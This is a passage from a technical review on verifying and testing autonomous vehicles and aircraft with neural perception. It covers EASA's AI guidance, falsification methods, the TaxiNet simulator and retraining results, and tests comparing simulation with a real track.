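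Issue 2 of EASA's concept paper on AI, from March 2024, covers systems that assist people (Level 1) and systems that act automatically under human oversight (Level 2). In June 2026, EASA (2026) released Proposed Issue 03 for comment. It adds advanced automation (Level 3), in which the human user may be remote or absent, and techniques such as reinforcement learning.

The agency is also turning its guidance into rules, and in November 2025 it proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation in response to the EU's AI Act. The proposal prepares for requirements on Levels 1 and 2, according to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025). EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply the framework to specific areas of aviation. An aircraft that taxis by camera would probably be Level 2 with a supervising pilot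 and Level 3 without one.

For a conference of aviation authorities in September 2026, EASA (2026) summarised the evidence it expects. Applicants should be able to explain

- what the system is for and where its operating limits lie;
- how they selected and labelled the data, and whether the data are representative;
- how they verified that the model generalises and is robust;
- whether the validation covers normal, abnormal and rare conditions, and how it connects to the safety assessment;
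- how they will detect changes in the data or a decline in performance after deployment.

ScenicProver's assurance cases mainly help with the fourth item, because they connect component tests to a claim about the whole system. They don't cover how the developers chose the training data. The conference paper calls for evidence in proportion to the risk but gives no formula for combining probabilities.

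According to the paper, an AI tool may not need qualification (formal approval for safety-related work) if people or other tools fully and independently verify its outputs. Claude Code's proofs seem to fit this case because Lean checks them. Regulators would still have to trust Lean, as well as ScenicProver's translation of the vehicle's code and contracts into Lean.

Applicants must largely decide for themselves how to meet EASA's objectives. Werner (2026), in *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation*, notes that no regulatory guidelines yet exist on the tools and methods to use. In a joint project called ForMuLA, EASA and the equipment maker Collins Aerospace showed that formal methods can supply some of the evidence. For a network that estimates the remaining life of mechanical bearings, they found that these methods could help verify stability,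 robustness and intended behaviour. Ground crews use the network's output for maintenance, so the project did not test a closed loop.

### Foundation models as components

Foundation models are large, general-purpose models, such as those that process both images and language. A vehicle could use one to interpret a scene or plan a route, but such a model is much harder to specify than a network that returns two numbers. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, October 2026) presents a research agenda for vehicles and robots that contain these models.

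The agenda proposes that foundation models translate their observations into an explicit description of the scene, with objects, positions and degrees of uncertainty, rather than control the vehicle directly. Contracts would specify what this description must contain and when the model has to report "unknown". Other software would plan from the description, and a run-time monitor would hand control to a simpler, verified controller if the safety conditions no longer held.

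The description can introduce new errors. If it omits a pedestrian, the planner's reasoning may be correct for the described scene and still cause a collision. Zheng and colleagues therefore want each item in the description to include its source, its uncertainty and the conditions under which it is valid. They leave open how to prove that the description matches the physical scene.

Foundation models would also help engineers build the safety argument by proposing contracts, tests and proofs, which independent programs would check. The AI-written drone proofs already work this way. Zheng and colleagues recommend starting with such tasks, where a program can check the answer, then combining evidence for whole systems, and only later trying to verify foundation models directly.

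They warn against combining proofs, test statistics and field observations into one confidence score, because these kinds of evidence have different strengths and limits. ScenicProver calculates a single probability, but its assurance case also shows which parts come from tests, proofs and assumptions. For instance, the 94.59 per cent in the braking study allows for one percentage point of failure from the assumption about the brakes. An engineer can use this information to decide whether to test the brakes or the sensors next.

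The agenda reports no new experiments, but the studies it cites tested individual parts of the proposal. For example, the TARGET tool uses a foundation model to translate traffic rules into a restricted language, then generates driving tests from the result. Other researchers have verified an emergency braking controller, trained by reinforcement learning, together with a model of the car. Zheng and colleagues say that combining such evidence into a defensible claim about a complete system is an open research problem.

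## Do the predictions hold when the whole system is run?

Every guarantee above depends on a model of some part of the system. Running the complete system, with the real network in the loop, can show whether the models leave out something important. Most of these tests run in simulators, which are also models, and only a few use real vehicles.

Engineers can choose test runs at random or search for runs that violate the requirement, a method called falsification. For a vehicle that steers by camera, the search space includes every image the camera might record. An undirected search wastes most of its runs on cases where the network's output is correct or its mistake does no harm.

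### Confining the search

Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia (2017), in *Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components*, narrow the search by replacing the network with two extreme versions, an optimistic one that is always right and a pessimistic one that is always wrong. Neither version needs images, so a search program only has to vary a few numbers, such as a car's starting speed and its distance from an obstacle. The procedure has five steps:

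1. Find the starts from which the system is safe with the optimistic version. All other starts are unsafe even with perfect perception.
2. Find the starts from which the system is safe with the pessimistic version.
3. Remove these from the starts found in step 1. What remains is the region of uncertainty, where safety depends on the network.
4. Search for images from this region that the network misclassifies.
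5. Simulate the complete system with these images to find out which mistakes lead to a violation.

Changing one pixel at a time would be infeasible in step 4, so Dreossi and colleagues described each image by three numbers: the sideways position of the car ahead, its distance and the brightness. A program turned these numbers into a picture of a car on a desert road. The researchers tested the network on 1,000 evenly spread combinations and interpolated between the results to map where it was likely to miss the car.

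A network that is sometimes wrong can be more dangerous than one that is always wrong. This can't happen in a braking system where the network can only raise an alarm, because the most harmful thing it can do is never raise one. But a car that alternates between braking for a pedestrian and driving on may hit someone it would have missed by doing either consistently. Step 3 can miss such collisions because it removes a starting state from the search if the car is safe from there when the network is always wrong. The weakest-assumption method avoids this problem because its pessimistic stage allows any estimate at any time.

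### The emergency-braking example

In the main example, a simulated car approaches a stationary one at up to 40 mph from up to 60 metres away. Within 30 metres, radar measures the distance. Beyond that, the car relies on an image classifier called AlexNet, so the classifier's mistakes matter only when the car starts more than 30 metres away.

Dreossi and colleagues simulated several starts with images that AlexNet was likely to misread. A negative distance in the table means the simulated car continued past the point of collision.

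| Starting speed | Starting distance | Smallest distance during the run |
|---|---|---|
| 25 mph | 40 m | −24.60 m |
| 27 mph | 45 m | −23.86 m |
| 31 mph | 56 m | −24.38 m |
| 24 mph | 35 m | 7.40 m |
| 25 mph | 45 m | 7.67 m |
| 28 mph | 50 m | 9.93 m |

The last three runs were safe despite the mistakes.

AlexNet tended to miss cars in the middle of the road, between the two lanes. When the researchers repeated the 27 mph run with the car ahead placed to one side, AlexNet detected it, and the braking car stopped more than 9 metres away. Another network, Inception-v3, misread a picture of a car less than 5 metres away, but this had no effect because the radar covers that distance.

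In a second example, a car in a driving simulator had to brake for cows. Its network classified 95 per cent of the validation images correctly. The researchers varied the cow's position, its rotation and the amount of red in the image, and found a cluster of images that the network misclassified. Most simulations with these images ended in a collision.

Dreossi and colleagues do not expect to prove such systems correct, because their method samples both the starting conditions and the images. They suggest that the same division could support a proof if a verifier analysed the two extreme versions and a systematic search covered the whole region of uncertainty.

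### TaxiNet in a flight simulator

*Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* describes tests of the complete taxiing system in the X-Plane flight simulator. Boeing gave researchers in Berkeley a version of TaxiNet without saying which images it had been trained on, so they did not know in advance where it might be weak. They used VerifAI, a toolkit that generates simulator runs from a formal description of the conditions and checks each run against a requirement.

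The runs varied the time of day, clouds, rain, and the aircraft's starting position and heading. Because the aircraft could start up to 8 metres from the centre line, the team relaxed Boeing's 1.5-metre limit by giving the aircraft 10 seconds to come within that distance. It then had to stay there for the rest of the 30-second run.

Of about 4,000 random runs, only 55.2 per cent met this requirement, and in 9.1 per cent the aircraft left the runway. When the researchers repeated the failed runs with the true position and heading in place of the network's estimates, all of them passed. This is the optimistic version again, and it shows that the network caused the failures. The team identified several conditions behind them:

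- In the dim light of early morning, the aircraft consistently failed to follow the line.
- About 1,450 metres along the runway, an intersection hides the markings, and the aircraft veered off completely.
- On clear afternoons, the aircraft's own shadow appears in the image. Performance fluctuated as the shadow moved, and the fluctuations disappeared when the team turned off shadows in the simulator.

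Tyre marks, which the researchers had expected to matter, had a negligible effect.

The share of failed runs, 44.8 per cent, is close to the 47 per cent that the model checker calculated from TaxiNet's confusion matrices only by coincidence, because the calculation used much wider limits of 8 metres and 35 degrees. The closest comparison is the share of aircraft that left the paved surface, which was 9.1 per cent in the simulator and 21 per cent in the calculation. Even this is not a fair test, because the starting positions, conditions and run lengths all differed.

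Watson and colleagues advise against taking probabilities from such high-level models literally. In *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, they say they expect more accurate models to give lower failure probabilities.

The causes of failure are easier to compare than the rates. The early-morning failures fit the scenario study's finding that TaxiNet is much less accurate in dark images. The shadow, however, appears in bright weather, so a single table for bright images would average over images with and without it. The shadow also stays in view throughout a 30-second run, so the mistakes it causes are likely to persist, and the Markov chain does not model that persistence.

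### What retraining changed

The team trained new versions of the network with the same number of images as the original and tested each in the same way.

| Training images | Met the requirement | Left the runway |
|---|---|---|
| original | 55.2% | 9.1% |
| random conditions | 82% | 3.9% |
| evenly spread conditions | 83% | 0.6% |
| more images from the runway's start and intersection | 86% | 0.5% |

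Retraining removed the dependence on time of day and clouds. The last retrained version rarely left the runway at the intersection, but it still typically strayed several metres from the line there. It performed worse than the others on the rest of the runway.

Adding images of a known failure can make the whole system worse. The researchers took the version trained on random conditions and enlarged its training set by 20 per cent. With more images from random conditions, 85 per cent of runs met the requirement, compared with 73 per cent when the added images were of the intersection. Engineers therefore have to retest the full range of conditions after retraining, even if they meant to fix only one fault.

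### From the simulator to a real car

A simulated failure is useful only if the real vehicle can fail in the same way. Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, checked this with a Lincoln car running the open-source driving system Apollo. They built a detailed simulation of a test site in California. In their scenario, the car turns right at an intersection while a pedestrian starts to cross, hesitates and then walks on. The car's centre must stay more than 2.5 metres from the pedestrian.

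About 2 per cent of 1,294 simulated runs violated this requirement. The team selected seven cases and ran each several times on the track with a pedestrian dummy.

| Result in simulation | Cases | Track runs | Unsafe track runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| unsafe | 2 | 8 | 5 |
| safe, but close to unsafe settings | 3 | 10 | 1 |
| safe, surrounded by safe settings | 2 | 5 | 0 |

The simulator was a good guide to which tests were worth running. Cases that failed in simulation also failed in 62.5 per cent of their track runs, including one collision, and cases that passed in simulation also passed in 93.3 per cent. The first figure comes from only eight runs, so its 95 per cent confidence interval is wide, from about 24 to 91 per cent. The team also chose the cases deliberately, so these figures do not estimate how often the car would fail at such intersections in general.

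Individual runs matched the simulation less well. In the one unexpected failure, the car came within 1.94 metres of the dummy, compared with 5.85 metres in simulation. In another case, the smallest distance ranged from 3.4 to 14.4 metres over five track runs. Some of this variation came from the equipment, because a person had to start the dummy when a timer ran out.

To separate such errors from errors in the simulator, Fremont and colleagues used the actual timings from four track runs to simulate each run again five times. They compared the paths using the Skorokhod metric, which measures the largest deviation between two paths in position or time. A 1-metre difference at one point counts as 1, and so does a 1-second delay throughout. The simulated paths differed from the real ones by 5 to 11 on average, but from each other by only 1 to 4.

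With a reliable limit on this deviation, engineers could transfer a guarantee from the simulator to the road by requiring a larger safety margin in simulation. Here the margin would have to be impractically large. In the safest of the seven cases, the simulated car stayed 3.45 metres beyond the required distance, so a 5-metre deviation in position could still have made the real run unsafe. The researchers conclude that their simulator is not yet accurate enough to provide guarantees about the real car.

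They attribute only one of the six unsafe track runs to perception. In that run, which ended in the collision, Apollo failed to detect the dummy for at least a second. In another, it wrongly predicted that the pedestrian would walk around the car. In the other four, it switched between giving way and driving on. A perception contract would have addressed only the missed detection. The taxiing studies could focus on perception because their controller is a short program that works when the estimates are correct. A complete driving system also has to predict what other people will do.

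### What a search can establish

When falsification finds a failure, engineers can replay the run, find the cause and check whether a repair removes the fault. If the search finds nothing, the system may still have failures that the search did not reach.

Engineers can estimate a failure probability from test results only if they choose the runs in a suitable way. The 4,000 X-Plane runs were random samples, so they give a fairly precise estimate that the original system leaves the runway in 8 to 10 per cent of simulated runs under the chosen mix of conditions. In a later experiment, the researchers used a search that learned where one of the retrained versions failed. The search eventually placed 79 per cent of its starts between 1,400 and 1,600 metres along the runway, around the intersection. The failure rate in such a search would greatly overstate how often failures occur. Vin and colleagues,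 who draw their test runs from a fixed distribution, also note that falsification, which searches for failures, gives no probabilistic guarantee.

Failures may also carry over from a model to the real system more easily than guarantees do. The model only has to be accurate along the failing run for a failure to carry over, but it must cover everything the real system can do for a guarantee to hold. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* cites research from 2026 in which failures found in learned world models also occurred in real systems.

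### Predicted and observed failures

Few studies compare the result of a compositional analysis with how often the complete system fails, and most of these comparisons use simulators. The table lists the main examples from earlier sections, along with the proof for a racing car that used a geometric sensor model.

| System | Prediction | Observation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waypoint task, original conditions (Peper and colleagues) | at least 58% of runs succeed | 100% | simulation without images |
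| Waypoint task, shifted estimates | at least 58%, if the model still applies | 2.5 to 50.5% | simulation without images |
| Emergency braking (Cleaveland and colleagues) | a range of safety probabilities for each cell width | 34% safe, within every range | driving simulator |
| Racing car with conformal error bounds (Geng and colleagues) | errors stay within the bounds in at least 95% of runs | 97.5% | simulation |
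| Racing car with a geometric LiDAR model | all runs safe | 80, 90, 90 and 0% for four controllers | real track |

The braking study is the most informative test of a compositional prediction because the model predicted faster runs with braking from detection rates collected at a constant low speed. However, the same simulator supplied the data and the test runs.

The results in the shifted waypoint environments do not contradict the theorem, because its assumption no longer held, but they show how misleading a correct calculation can be when conditions change. The racing car's failures on the real track had a similar cause, since the real scans differed from the modelled ones.

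Several recent studies test other kinds of guarantees:

- *VISION-SLS* (2026) computes tubes, which are sets meant to contain a vehicle's path, for a quadrotor model with ten state variables and an onboard camera. The quadrotor stayed within its tubes and violated no constraint in any trial. A controller that gathered information without allowing for uncertainty succeeded in only 29 per cent of trials.
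- Ma, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees*, combine reachability analysis with a learned image generator. They test their controllers in flight and driving simulators and on a miniature car in a physical environment.
- *RL-Guided PAC-NMPC for Probabilistically-Safe Perception-Based Navigation in Unknown Environments* (2026) tests a navigation method with probabilistic safety guarantees on a real fixed-wing aircraft. The method succeeded in 80 per cent of hardware trials, compared with 40 per cent for each of two alternatives.

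The aircraft tests also show that performance can drop outside a simulator. One of the alternatives, a controller trained by reinforcement learning, did much worse on the real aircraft than in simulation, possibly because of sensor noise and differences between real and simulated motion. The other built a map of obstacles, and noise from the depth camera sometimes entered the map despite two filters. Both problems arose even though a motion-capture system supplied the aircraft's position and speed. The quadcopter landings described earlier also relied on motion capture.

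Tests on real vehicles can quickly refute a strict safety bound, but confirming one takes far longer. Suppose a calculation shows that a system fails in at most 2 of 10,000 runs, the limit for the no-entry-sign detector. Supporting this bound with 95 per cent confidence would take about 15,000 independent runs without a failure. In the pedestrian tests, eight people needed half a day to set up the equipment and another half a day for about 25 runs. At that rate, 15,000 runs would take about 600 half-days, not counting setup.
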